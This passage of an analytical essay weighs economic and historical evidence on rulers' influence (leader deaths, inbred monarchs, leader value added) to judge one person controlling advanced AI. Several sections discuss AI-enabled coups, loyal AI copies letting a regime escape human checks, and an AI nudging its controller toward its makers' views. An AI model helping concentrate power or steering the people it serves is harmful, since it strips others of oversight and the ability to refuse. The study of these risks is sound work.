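# What the historical record of rulers' influence implies about one person controlling advanced AI

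## What is being compared when past rulers are used to judge a future controller of AI?

Historians and social scientists have argued since the nineteenth century about how much individual rulers change the countries they govern, and in the past two decades economists have tried to measure it. Some researchers worry that one person could end up in command of advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people now do and, with robots, much of the physical work. Nobody has ever held such a position, so people who want to guess what it would be like look to the closest precedents: kings, presidents and dictators. Whether those rulers are a good guide depends on what one measures about them and what one hopes to predict.

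### Leader effects

A leader effect is the difference in a country's outcomes between having one ruler and having another who could plausibly have held the post. This comparison makes the measure stricter than it looks.

*Jefferson and Lincoln* (Mukunda, 2013) describes a case where the effect was large. William Seward was the front-runner for the Republican nomination, but Abraham Lincoln won it and made Seward his secretary of state. When South Carolina's militia besieged Fort Sumter, Seward wanted to give the fort up peacefully because he expected the South to return to the Union within months. Lincoln sent supplies instead. Southern forces opened fire, and the North, which had been wavering, united behind the war. Lincoln's leader effect is the difference between what followed and what would have followed if Seward had been president.

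The Louisiana Purchase, Thomas Jefferson's best-known achievement, was an enormous event, but his leader effect there was roughly nil. John Adams or James Madison would probably have been president in his place, and both supported the purchase and could have carried it out. The effect would be huge if Jefferson were compared with an imaginary president who opposed the purchase. Mukunda's own definition, quoted in Big Think's *Measuring Lincoln*, compares a leader with the most likely alternative. Any estimate of a leader effect depends on an assumption about who else might have had the job.

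### Great men and structural forces

The older dispute was about whether rulers matter at all. Thomas Carlyle, the Scottish essayist, argued in lectures of 1840 that the history of human accomplishment is essentially the history of great men. Tolstoy, in *War and Peace* (1869), called great men "labels giving names to events". He argued that Napoleon could invade Russia only because millions of soldiers and carriers consented to go, and that there would have been no war if enough corporals had refused to serve a second term. Marx, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), gave individuals somewhat more room, writing that people make their own history, but under inherited circumstances they did not choose. Max Weber took a position between these camps. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their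 will despite resistance. The economists Jones and Olken, in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), read Weber as allowing individuals a large role where bureaucracy and custom do not stand in their way, and they place their statistical results closest to that view.

Historians still argue about what would have happened without Stalin. Stephen Kotkin, one of Stalin's biographers, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2014 that if Stalin had died in the 1920s, the chance of forced wholesale collectivization of Soviet farming would have been "near zero". The famine that came with collectivization killed between five and seven million people. Kotkin argues that Trotsky would not have done the same in Stalin's place, because he shared many of Stalin's beliefs but had much less ability and resolve. David-Fox (2016) objects in *The Leader and the System* that biographers who concentrate on the leader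 tend to skip the harder question of how the Soviet system shaped Stalin. The Counterfactual History Review's *The Collectivization Counterfactual* (2014) raises the question of whether a Soviet Union without Stalin's forced industrialization could have withstood the German invasion of 1941. Kotkin may well be right about collectivization in 1930, but what would have happened in 1941 would still be uncertain, because a leader's effects get harder to estimate over longer periods.

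Tolstoy's argument rests on the soldiers' consent, so that part of it would no longer apply if machines carried out the orders. Marx's argument would be less affected, since a person commanding machines would still start from inherited circumstances.

### The sole controller

A sole controller is one person whose instructions a dominant body of advanced AI systems follows, and whom nobody else can overrule. This definition assumes that advanced AI does most of the work, including the work of soldiers and officials, that the systems do what their instructions require, and that the instructions come from one person.

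Each of these assumptions could fail separately. On the second, the 2026 essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability) considers it fairly likely that developers will build the first such systems to follow instructions or intentions rather than values of their own. One person or a few could then be in charge. The third assumption is far from present conditions. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1 percent.

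A head of state who uses AI is not yet a sole controller. Even with excellent AI advisers and a fleet of drones, such a leader still governs through ministers and generals who can refuse, usually faces courts or a party that can intervene, and deals with foreign governments that have their own AI. The chief executive of an AI company is even further from sole control, because a board can dismiss them, engineers can resign, and a government can regulate the company or take it over. *AI-enabled coups*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI's help. To become a sole controller, one of them would have to remove everyone else's ability to refuse.

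### From past dictators to advanced technology

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) connects the historical record to this position most directly. Hitler, Mao and Stalin showed what the paper calls malevolent traits, meaning strongly marked narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism or sadism. They were also directly involved in several of the worst atrocities in history, among them the Holocaust, the Great Leap Forward and the Great Terror. Althaus and Baumann think personality was part of the cause, since some other autocrats did far less harm, including Khrushchev and Gorbachev, who broadly shared Stalin's Marxist-Leninist ideology. They add that malevolent people often rise to power. Finally, they ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient AI and with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology for copying a person's mind onto a computer,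 which would let a dictator rule without dying. The result could be lock-in, where one set of goals or institutions persists for a very long time with little chance of change.

They grant that the link between traits and atrocities is a correlation, that historians may find malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than personality. They call the evidence tying malevolent rulers to broad dangers such as great-power war "fairly weak".

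The comparison with Khrushchev is also difficult because he differed from Stalin in freedom of action as well as in character. David-Fox, reviewing Oleg Khlevniuk's biography of Stalin, recounts that a collective leadership re-emerged within days of Stalin's death, so Khrushchev had colleagues to reckon with. It is hard to tell how much of the difference in harm came from character and how much from freedom of action.

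Historians can check everything up to the thought experiment, because it concerns real rulers. The thought experiment extrapolates the relation between character and harm to conditions where nobody has observed it. Hitler and Stalin worked through other people, faced foreign armies and died. Removing those limits might multiply the harm such a person does, but it might also change how the person behaves. Kotkin traces Stalin's suspicion of everyone to the struggle for power and to a regime that felt surrounded by enemies, so a ruler whom nobody could threaten might be less suspicious.

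### Four parts of influence

The trouble with Khrushchev suggests splitting influence into parts, so that a change in one does not pass for a change in another.

1. Freedom from checks: how far other people or institutions can block or reverse the person's decisions.
2. Capacity: how far the person can turn a decision into the intended result.
3. Reach and duration: how many people the decisions affect, and for how long.
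4. Differences among possible holders: how far the people who might occupy the position differ in aims and ability.

A ruler's freedom from checks, his capacity to achieve what he wants, and how far his aims differ from those of other possible rulers can vary independently. Neville Chamberlain had little freedom from checks. Mukunda, in *The paths of glory* (2011), finds that where Chamberlain disagreed with the other plausible prime ministers about appeasing Germany, British policy followed the others' preferences. Stalin had far more freedom but limited capacity. He could force peasants into collective farms, but harvests fell when he had expected them to rise. Weber's definition of power covers freedom and capacity but not whether another person would have wanted anything different.

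Jones and Olken's model of economic growth shows how some of the parts combine. They write a country's growth in a given year as

$$g = \nu + \theta l + \varepsilon$$

where $\nu$ stands for the country's lasting characteristics, $l$ for the quality of its leader and $\varepsilon$ for chance. The number $\theta$ measures how strongly leader quality moves growth. When one leader replaces another, the difference between them adds

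$$2\theta^2\sigma_l^2(1-\rho)$$

to the variance of the change in growth. Here $\sigma_l$ is the spread of quality among leaders and $\rho$ is the correlation between a leader and the successor. Freedom from checks and capacity both go into $\theta$. Differences among possible holders go into $\sigma_l$ and $\rho$. Reach and duration have no symbol at all, because the model deals with one country's growth in the years around a change of leader.

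If $\rho$ is close to 1, or $\sigma_l$ is close to 0, the term is close to 0 even when $\theta$ is large. Jones and Olken warn that their test could then find no effect even if leaders do affect growth. Jefferson is an example, because he was an able president but the alternatives would have done much the same.

The term also contains only squares, so a leader who ruins an economy and one who rescues it count equally. This is the right way to treat influence in general, because its size is separate from its value. Lincoln and Stalin both had great influence. Mukunda's theory predicts that leaders who skip the usual vetting will cluster at both ends of historians' rankings of US presidents, and the rankings strongly support it. In a 2026 online debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, Seth argues that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others,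 so an average person in control of superintelligent AI would probably do good. Seth adds that relying on this is unsafe because malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. Seth's opponent, cousin_it, expects an elite in control to mistreat everyone else. They disagree about whether the influence would be good or bad, but both assume it would be immense.

### Two opposite ways for the estimates to mislead

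One argument that historical estimates are too low is that past rulers worked under limits that advanced AI could remove. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) observes that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters who can abandon or overthrow them. If AI loyal to the dictator ran the key functions of the state, that dependence would end, and an army of drones and robots could put down uprisings. The regime could also last longer, because it could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and go on replacing its workforce with fresh copies. In the extreme, the paper says, almost all global power could end up with "even just one person", which is far more than any past ruler held. Seth similarly describes historical analyses as studies of people with "relative tiny scraps of power and knowledge". MacAskill and Moorhouse describe what technology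 could permit, which is weaker than evidence that it will happen, but they give good reason to think a sole controller would fall outside the range that anyone has measured.

The controller's identity may also matter less than the best-known examples suggest. Hitler, Mao and Stalin come up in this discussion because of the harm they did, so they are a poor sample of people with great power. If advanced AI would cure diseases or make most people richer under any plausible controller, those benefits would not be a leader effect, just as the Louisiana Purchase was not. Mukunda argues that selection usually makes the person who gets a job closely resemble those who nearly got it, and the people in a position to control advanced AI may come from a narrow pool, although someone who seized control in a coup would have skipped the selection. A commenter in the 2026 debate adds that the AI itself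 could nudge its controller towards whatever outlook its makers had given it. Quite different people might then give similar instructions.

The argument for larger effects is mostly about checks, capacity, reach and duration, while the argument for smaller ones is mostly about how alike the candidates would be. Both could be correct, in which case the overall effect depends on their relative sizes. In Jones and Olken's formula, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.99 cuts the typical change that a new leader brings to a tenth. A more than tenfold rise in $\theta$ would outweigh even that much similarity if the formula still held, but applying it so far from the economies it was built for is also an extrapolation.

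## How much have individual rulers changed their countries?

Comparing growth under successive leaders isn't enough to estimate θ, the strength of a leader's influence in Jones and Olken's model, because the economy also affects who is in charge. American voters tend to keep presidents during booms and remove them in recessions, and coups are rarer when growth is high. If growth picks up under a new leader, the old one may have lost office in a slump that was about to end anyway.

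Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the business cycle, so if growth changes unusually often around them, the change of leader is the most likely reason.

### Fifty-seven deaths in office

Jones and Olken listed every national leader in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these 1,108 leaders, 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, because whatever provokes an assassination might also disturb the economy. Growth figures existed for 62 of the remaining 77 deaths, and five of those came too soon after another leader's death in the same country, so the final sample was 57.

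For each death, they compared average growth over the five years before with average growth over the five years after. They left out the year of the death so that disruption from the handover would not count as an effect of the leader. Some of the differences were large. Samora Machel, who had set up a one-party communist state in Mozambique, died in a plane crash in 1986. Growth had averaged −7.7 percent a year under him and averaged 2.4 percent afterwards. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death.

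Cases like these prove little by themselves, since growth in poor countries swings about a good deal whoever is in power, and in many of the 57 cases nothing much happened. The useful comparison is between the changes that followed deaths and the changes that luck alone would produce. If annual growth has variance $\sigma^2$, an average over $T$ years has variance $\sigma^2/T$, and the difference between two such averages has variance $2\sigma^2/T$. Jones and Olken's statistic $J$ divides each squared change by that amount and averages over all $Z$ deaths:

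$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{Z}\frac{(\text{POST}_i-\text{PRE}_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2/T}$$

If leaders make no difference, $J$ should be close to 1. If they do, the variance also includes the term for a change of leader, with $\sigma_l$ again the spread of leaders' quality and $\rho$ the correlation between successive leaders, and $J$ should come out near

$$J = \frac{2\sigma^2/T + 2\theta^2\sigma_l^2(1-\rho)}{2\sigma^2/T} = 1+\frac{T\,\theta^2\sigma_l^2(1-\rho)}{\sigma^2}$$

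Leader quality has no natural unit, so one can set $\sigma_l$ to 1. Then θ is the extra annual growth that comes from a leader one standard deviation above average, meaning one better than about five leaders in six. Rearranging gives

$$\theta^2 = \frac{(J-1)\,\sigma^2}{T(1-\rho)}$$

The data gave $J = 1.312$. With $\sigma = 0.060$, $T = 5$ and $\rho = 0$,

$$\theta^2 = \frac{0.312\times 0.0036}{5} \approx 0.000225, \qquad \theta \approx 0.015$$

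That is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. (Jones and Olken report 1.47; the difference comes from rounding the inputs.) Growing that much faster for a decade would make a country roughly 15 percent richer. Setting $\rho$ to zero is probably cautious too, since the true effect would be larger if successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace.

The estimate is not very precise. Chance alone would produce a $J$ this high about six times in a hundred. If changes in growth follow a normal distribution, a rough 95 percent range for $J$ is 0.94 to 1.97, which puts θ between zero and about 2.6 points. Jones and Olken also ran a test that doesn't assume any particular distribution. They ranked the change at each death against changes in the same country at other dates, then checked whether more deaths than expected fell near the top or bottom. Chance would produce a result as extreme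 as theirs less than twice in a hundred. Both results are stronger when leaders who had held office for under two years are excluded. The evidence that leaders affect growth at all is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figure of 1.5 points.

Two checks support the method. Repeating the test with false death dates, five or six years before the real ones, showed no unusual change in growth. Growth in the years before leaders died also did not predict when they would die.

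The average change in growth across the 57 deaths was −0.10 points, which is practically zero, because countries that did better after losing a leader roughly offset those that did worse. Jones and Olken also looked for signs that power corrupts rulers over time. If it did, growth should recover more after the death of a long-serving ruler, but neither age nor time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall.

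Later economists asked which qualities of a leader matter. Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) extended the data on leaders back to 1875. Berry and Fowler (2021) report in *Leadership or luck?* that Besley and his colleagues found that growth falls when a less educated leader replaces a more educated one and rises when the reverse happens. A leader's education, unlike growth under that leader, can at least be observed before the leader takes office.

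### Where leaders had an effect and where they did not

The average effect is 1.5 points, but it differs greatly between autocracies and democracies. Jones and Olken separated the two using the Polity score, which rates a country's political institutions from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). They counted leaders of countries scoring zero or below as autocrats. For the 29 autocrats, $J$ was 1.621, which the formula above converts to a θ of about 2.1 points a year. For the 22 democrats, $J$ was 1.000, exactly the value expected from chance alone.

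They then split the sample further. The last column below gives the probability, from the ranking test, that chance alone would produce changes as unusual as those they observed.

| Leaders who died in office | Deaths | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Autocrats | 29 | 0.040 |
| Democrats | 22 | 0.106 |
| Autocrats, no political parties | 9 | 0.001 |
| Autocrats, political parties exist | 15 | 0.602 |
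| Low-income countries | 15 | 0.264 |
| Middle-income countries | 24 | 0.096 |
| High-income countries | 15 | 0.042 |

Autocrats had strong effects when there were no political parties, but no detectable effects when they had to deal with parties. Legislatures made a similar difference. Both are examples of executive constraints, meaning institutions such as parties, legislatures and courts that can block a ruler's decisions. The pattern fits the idea that rulers matter most when nobody can stop them, although nine deaths is a small sample to base it on. It was less clear whether it mattered how autocrats had come to power. In one test, only those who had seized power had substantial effects, but the ranking test showed little difference between them and other autocrats.

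The result for the poorest countries is more surprising, because 11 of those 15 leaders were autocrats, who might be expected to have unusual freedom to act. Jones and Olken speculate that many of these states were too weak to carry out what their rulers wanted. Economists would say they lacked state capacity, a government's practical ability to tax, administer and enforce its decisions. If Jones and Olken are right, a ruler who faces no checks still has little influence without a state that can carry out orders. The income figures are shaky, however. The effect in rich countries, where most of the leaders were democrats, disappears when the first year after the death is left out.

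Inflation shifted noticeably after autocrats died but not after democrats did, which suggests that many autocrats in effect controlled monetary policy. The evidence for changes in government spending was mixed, and the evidence for changes in trade was weak.

Jones and Olken found no evidence that leaders' deaths affected war. They scored each country-year from 0 for peace to 3 for a major armed conflict, and the scores did not change unusually when leaders died. Several variations, including one that counted only internal conflicts, gave the same result. This does not rule out that leaders influence war, because wars are rare and Jones and Olken warn that 57 deaths may be too few to detect an effect. One of the leaders who died was Ayatollah Khomeini, who had described Iran's war with Iraq in religious terms that reportedly obstructed peace talks for years.

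### Kings and their cousins

A leader's death determines when they leave office, but someone still chooses the successor, and the state of the economy may influence that choice. Studies of leaders' deaths also have no separate measure of a leader's quality, so they infer it from economic growth, the outcome they are trying to explain. Studying hereditary monarchies partly avoids both problems, since the crown usually went to the eldest son regardless of his ability.

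*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, *Econometrica*, 2025) used this to study 339 monarchs in 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Its ratings of the monarchs' ability come from Frederick Adams Woods, a lecturer in biology at MIT, who read histories and reference works in the early twentieth century and graded each ruler's intellect as high, low or in between. He also graded how each state fared during each reign, based on its finances, army, commerce, law and order, and much else. States tended to do better under abler rulers, with a correlation of about 0.6.

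That correlation could easily mislead. The same man graded both the kings and their kingdoms, and historians may think a king clever because his kingdom flourished. A flourishing kingdom might also have given its princes better tutors. Ottinger and Voigtländer needed a factor that affected kings' ability but was otherwise unrelated to the condition of their kingdoms, and they chose inbreeding.

Geneticists measure inbreeding as the probability that a person's two copies of a gene are identical because both descend from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 percent for the child of first cousins, 12.5 percent for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25 percent for the child of a brother and sister. The probability for Carlos II, the last Habsburg king of Spain, was 25.36 percent, because his parents were uncle and niece and earlier generations of his family had also married relatives. He did not talk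 until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined badly under him. The probability for Carlos III, who became king in 1759, was only 3.9 percent. Woods thought him efficient and well balanced, and Spain prospered under him.

A king's degree of inbreeding was fixed before he was born, so neither the events of his reign nor historians' opinions of him could change it. If kingdoms did worse under inbred kings, and inbreeding affected the kingdom only through the king, then the kings' shortcomings must explain the difference.

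The estimate comes from two comparisons. In the sample with data on borders, an increase of one standard deviation in inbreeding lowered a ruler's ability by 0.292 standard deviations. It also lowered the change in territory during the reign by about 4.7 percent. Dividing the effect on territory by the effect on ability gives

$$\frac{0.047}{0.292}\approx 0.16$$

A ruler one standard deviation abler therefore enlarged the state by about 16 percent. By the same calculation, such a ruler increased the state's urban population by about 14 percent, mostly by acquiring towns rather than through faster growth in towns the state already had. Taken at face value, Ottinger and Voigtländer's estimates imply that if Spain's rulers from 1500 to 1790 had been as little inbred as Prussia's, Spain would have gained 58 percent in European territory instead of losing 7 percent. But that figure combines the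 effects of 12 reigns and assumes that Spain's neighbours would not have stopped it from expanding.

The method fails if inbreeding was linked to a kingdom's fortunes other than through the ruler's ability. For example, a dynasty in trouble might have married cousins to each other to keep the family together. The next king would then be inbred and inherit a failing state, even though his inbreeding had not caused the failure. Ottinger and Voigtländer point out that royal families did not know inbreeding was harmful. That alone does not rule out the problem, because a troubled dynasty could still have married within the family for political reasons.

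Their better answer is to use only "hidden inbreeding," the part that came from marriages among more distant ancestors rather than from the king's own parents being closely related. A crisis that influenced whom the parents married cannot easily explain this part. The estimated effects are then somewhat larger, at about 21 percent for territory and 20 percent for urban population, though hidden inbreeding predicts ability less strongly than total inbreeding does. They also found that a state's past performance predicted neither the ability of its next ruler nor how well it did under him. Woods believed that marriages within successful dynasties produced superior rulers, so his prejudices would have led him to rate inbred kings higher, not lower.

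It is uncertain which traits inbreeding damaged. In an exploratory analysis, Ottinger and Voigtländer attribute about three-quarters of its effect to intelligence and a much smaller part to traits such as emotional stability. An inbred king's brothers and uncles may also have been inbred, and if they commanded his armies or governed his provinces, some of the effect came from them rather than from him. Neither point much weakens the conclusion that it mattered who ruled.

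A monarch's ability hardly mattered under strong constraints. Ottinger and Voigtländer rated the limits on each monarch year by year on a scale from 1 to 7, using the definitions behind the Polity score. England's rating fell from 5 to 1 when Charles I dissolved parliament in 1629 and began governing without it. They counted a ruler as constrained if the average rating in the years just before the reign was above 4, so the ruler's own conduct did not affect the classification. Ability and inbreeding strongly affected borders and urban population among unconstrained rulers but had almost no effect among constrained ones. The same pattern appears within England, where the link between a monarch's ability and the state's performance was strong before 1600 and vanished afterwards.

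Parliaments did not arise at random, and places that had them may have differed in other ways, such as having richer towns. Still, Jones and Olken found the same pattern among twentieth-century autocrats, using different outcomes and methods. This is probably the most useful result in the literature for thinking about a sole controller, who by definition would face no such constraint.

The records of monarchs also provide some evidence about war that the deaths of modern leaders could not. More capable monarchs took part in fewer international conflicts and won a larger share of their battles. They seem to have chosen their wars carefully and gained more land from them.

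For six of the states, Ottinger and Voigtländer could also estimate economic growth. A ruler one standard deviation more able raised annual growth per person by about 0.2 percentage points, far less than the 1.5 points another study found for leaders after 1945. But average growth in those centuries was only about 0.2 percent, so an increase of that size would double it. A ruler's influence may grow with what the economy is able to do, since even a very able monarch in 1500 had no factories to import. The comparison is rough because scholars had to reconstruct the early growth figures from incomplete records and the two studies define a leader's quality differently.

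### Knowing that leaders matter without knowing which

When research finds that leaders matter on average, people often try to name the good ones, and defenders of particular autocrats often cite growth under their rule. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. They could distinguish the effect from zero for only 44 of the 646 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete growth data.

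This is closer to a confirmation of Jones and Olken than a refutation. Individual leaders' effects are hard to estimate because annual growth is so noisy. Across countries, the standard deviation of leaders' true effects is about 1.5 percentage points, while the random part of growth in a single year has a standard deviation of about 5 points. A leader who serves six years provides only six annual figures to average, so most of the difference between leaders with high and low growth is due to luck or to lasting features of their countries.

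Easterly and Pennings deal with this by shrinkage, a technique that researchers also use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher whose class does brilliantly for one year is probably good, but probably not as good as the scores suggest, so the best guess lies between the class's result and the average for all teachers. For a leader $i$, after removing the growth common to the region in each year, the estimate is

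$$\hat\mu_i = \psi_i\,(\bar g_i - \gamma_i\,\bar g_{-i})$$

where $\bar g_i$ is average growth under that leader and $\bar g_{-i}$ is average growth under the country's other leaders. Subtracting part of $\bar g_{-i}$ allows for the country's own lasting advantages or handicaps. It is only a part, with $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 1, because growth under the other leaders is a noisy guide too. The shrinkage factor is

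$$\psi_i = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_c^2(1-\gamma_i)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/T_i}$$

Here $\sigma_\mu$ is the spread of true leader effects, $\sigma_c$ the spread of lasting differences between countries, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the noise in annual growth and $T_i$ the leader's years in office. The factor rises from near 0 towards 1 as growth becomes steadier and the leader stays longer.

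For a leader who serves six years, the values Easterly and Pennings use in their simulations (1.5 points for $\sigma_\mu$, 1 point for $\sigma_c$, 5 points for $\sigma_\varepsilon$, and 0.57 for $\gamma$) give a factor of about 0.33. If growth under this leader beat expectations by 3 points a year, which most commentators would call a triumph, the best estimate of the leader's own contribution would be 1 point. The 95 percent range would run from about −1.4 to 3.4, so the contribution could even be negative. For the range to exclude zero, growth would have to beat expectations by more than 7 points a year for all six years.

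In those simulations, judging leaders by average growth produced errors more than twice as large as assuming that all leaders were identical.

Leaders can still differ in their effects on growth even if we can't tell which ones matter. Somebody who tosses each coin in a large bag ten times can establish that some are biased, because too many give lopsided results, and still be unable to say which ones. Jones and Olken tested whether leaders affect growth, while Easterly and Pennings tried to identify which leaders do. Their estimates of the spread of leader effects are close. Jones and Olken, who used leaders' deaths, put it at 1.47 points. Easterly and Pennings put it at 1.33 by measuring how much more alike growth is in two years under the same leader than in two years under different leaders of the same country. They also calculate that about 40 percent of leaders would stand out if annual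 noise were 1 point instead of 5.

The leaders who do stand out are an odd mix. Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, ranks highest, with an estimated contribution of 3.25 percentage points to annual growth. Raoul Cédras, the general whose 1991 coup in Haiti led to international sanctions that wrecked the economy, ranks lowest. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are both listed among the leaders who harmed growth, partly because the method groups the United States with western Europe, which was booming at the time. Deng Xiaoping is not on the list, because Chinese growth was erratic and most of China's other leaders also presided over fast growth. These results are a reason to be cautious about crediting or blaming a particular ruler for a country's economy.

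In the journal version, *Leader value added*, Easterly and Pennings (2025) changed how they calculate uncertainty. They again conclude that relatively few leaders stand out and that many of those who do are surprises.

They disagree more with Jones and Olken about democracy. Their 2017 draft reported that leader effects could vary just as much in democracies as in autocracies, depending on the data and method. In the 2020 version, the spread in leader effects is 1.35 points among autocracies and countries in transition and 1.04 points among established democracies, a gap that could be due to chance. Growth in autocracies is also about twice as noisy, which makes it harder to identify the autocrats who matter. Leaders of established democracies made up 27 percent of the sample and 36 percent of those who stood out.

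Berry and Fowler reach the opposite conclusion. They measured how well the identity of the leader accounts for growth in each country, then repeatedly shuffled the order in which the leaders had served, keeping the length of each term, and measured again. The shuffled orders show how good the fit would be if the leaders were interchangeable. The real order fits better, and more so in autocracies than in democracies. With the same test, they found strong effects for sports coaches but little sign that chief executives influence their companies' performance.

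The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. The $J$ of 1.000 for democrats came from only 22 deaths, and the same rough calculation as before puts the top of its 95 percent range at about 2. If annual growth in democracies varies randomly by 2.6 points, as Easterly and Pennings estimate, a true effect of a full point a year could have gone undetected. So democratic leaders probably affect growth somewhat, and autocrats probably affect it more. The evidence that parties, legislatures and early modern parliaments reduce a ruler's influence is better than the evidence for a sharp difference between democracies and autocracies.

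### Do autocrats do more harm than good?

The evidence so far concerns the size of rulers' effects. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined their direction. Using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010, they calculated average growth under each of 661 autocrats and counted how many had growth significantly above or below the average for all countries and years. Chance alone would put about 17 autocrats (2.5 percent) in each group. They found about 22 (3.3 percent) in the upper group, too close to the chance result to mean anything, and about 45 (6.8 percent) in the lower one.

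The pattern held under most of the changes they made to the analysis, such as moving the line between autocracy and democracy or ignoring the first or last years of a reign. They also compared growth before and after the autocrats took power, and found that those with good records had mostly inherited good growth, while growth fell significantly when those with bad records arrived. They conclude that autocrats do affect growth, but only for the worse.

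This goes further than the evidence allows. The basic count attributes all growth during an autocrat's time in office to him, a measure that Easterly and Pennings found nearly useless. Rizio and Skali know that it is crude and chose it because it exaggerates leaders' importance, which should make any benevolent autocrats easier to find. But growth under autocrats averaged 0.8 points a year below the overall mean. If autocracies grow more slowly for reasons unrelated to the ruler, such as poverty or civil war, every autocrat's figure is lowered. More of them then land in the bad group and fewer in the good group, even if all autocrats are equally competent.

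Comparing a country's growth before and after an autocrat takes power is less open to this objection, because it measures the country against its own past. But autocrats often seize power during a crisis, and the crisis rather than the autocrat may cause the lower growth that follows.

Easterly and Pennings compared leaders with others in the same country and region and found a more even split. Leaving out established democracies, 15 leaders had significantly positive effects and 13 had significantly negative ones. In Jones and Olken's data, the average change in growth after an autocrat's death is also close to zero, at +0.4 points. A randomly chosen autocrat seems about as likely to be better than his country's other leaders as to be worse. Rizio and Skali may well be right that countries do worse for having autocrats at all, but that is a separate question.

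### What growth and territory leave out

Growth rates can fail to show how much harm a ruler did. Under Mao, China's growth averaged 1.7 percent, about the rate of a sluggish rich country. You couldn't tell from that figure that his Great Leap Forward had caused a famine in which millions starved. Income per person is an especially poor guide to mass death, because the dead are no longer counted in the population that income is divided by. Growth statistics also wouldn't show that Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who ruled the Central African Republic, had schoolchildren arrested and killed for protesting against uniforms made by his wife's company.

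Sometimes the worst years are missing from the data. Easterly and Pennings discard any year in which income per person rose or fell by more than 40 percent, because a few extreme values can distort the results and sources differ widely on them. This removes only 0.2 percent of the data, but Rwanda during the 1994 genocide is among the largest outliers removed. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of growth, but it would be a terrible choice for a study of how much harm a government can do.

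The measures for monarchs have a similar flaw, since a king who conquered his neighbour's towns scores well on territory and urban population whatever happened to the people who lived there. Woods included political liberty in his general grade for each state, but he combined it with the army, the harvest and the public buildings, so a king who suppressed his subjects' rights while filling his treasury could still get a good mark. Woods deliberately left out science, education, literature and the arts.

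The most important omission here is changes that outlast the ruler. The Great Leap Forward is again an example. Rizio and Skali recount that economists compared districts where officials pushed the policy harder with districts where they pushed it less, and still found damage to education and growth decades later. Comparing the five years before a ruler's death with the five years after cannot detect such damage if it affects both periods equally. The comparison can also miss lasting benefits. If a ruler founds institutions that every successor keeps, growth may continue unchanged after he dies, and he will seem to have made no difference.

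Shrinkage has a related problem. It treats growth under later leaders as evidence about the country, so a leader who made that growth possible gets less credit. Easterly and Pennings checked this by comparing each leader only with predecessors, and about as many leaders stood out as before. They still acknowledge that their approach gives too little credit to leaders like Nelson Mandela and Deng Xiaoping, who may have changed their countries permanently.

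Jones and Olken's method thus detects only the part of a ruler's influence that ends with the ruler's death. A ruler who changed a country's laws and values so thoroughly that no successor could undo the changes would have had more influence than anyone in their sample, but their test would not detect that influence when he died.

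## Do the rulers in these studies resemble someone who would control advanced AI?

Jones and Olken studied rulers who happened to die in office, and Ottinger and Voigtländer studied monarchs whom Woods had already graded. Neither pair chose rulers for their resemblance to someone who would control advanced AI alone, so there may be selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the cases studied differ systematically from the case of interest. Some of these effects make past rulers' influence look too small, and others too large.

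### Old rulers and famous ones

The leaders who died in office were about eight years older than the typical leader in power. Jones and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups in time in office, region, decade, national income and whether they were autocrats, taken together.

An old ruler's death may reveal less about his influence than a young ruler's. If a ruler makes his main reforms in his first ten years and his successor keeps them, growth continues as before when he dies, and the estimate of his influence is too low. A leader's age did not predict whether growth rose or fell after his death, but old leaders could still have weaker effects in both directions. The eight-year gap is modest, though, and probably doesn't change the estimate much.

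Leaving out violent exits may matter more. This excludes the 28 leaders who were assassinated, 21 who died in coups and 222 whom opponents deposed. A ruler who provokes people into removing him is more likely than most to have been doing something drastic, so a sample without such rulers probably understates how much rulers in general can change. The comparison with a sole controller of AI is less clear, since nobody could depose that person. In that respect, an autocrat who dies naturally after twenty years in power is a better precedent than one who is overthrown. For leaders who had at least two years in office, $J$ is 1.392, or about 1.7 points of growth a year by the earlier formula, instead of 1.5.

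Arguments from Hitler, Stalin and Mao err in the opposite direction, because these three come from the far end of the distribution. If the quality of the 1,108 leaders in Jones and Olken's data were normally distributed, with each standard deviation worth 1.47 percentage points of annual growth, the worst leader would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations below average. His country's growth would be about 4.7 points a year lower than under an average leader. About two-thirds of the leaders would be within 1.5 points of the average.

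History's most notorious rulers were the worst of a large number, so judging a sole controller of advanced AI by them overstates the effect to expect from one person, unless the route to power favours people like them. Jones and Olken's list of rulers' deaths avoids this problem because it includes obscure rulers as well as famous ones, such as a prime minister of Iceland who died in a house fire.

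### When the successor resembles the dead ruler

A ruler's death reveals his influence only if the next ruler governs differently. When Mohammed V of Morocco died in 1961, his son Hassan II took over. If father and son governed in much the same way, economic growth would barely have changed that year, even if each of them had a large effect on it.

Jones and Olken's figure of 1.47 points assumes that ρ, the correlation between successive leaders, is zero, as though each country drew its next leader out of a hat. For other values,

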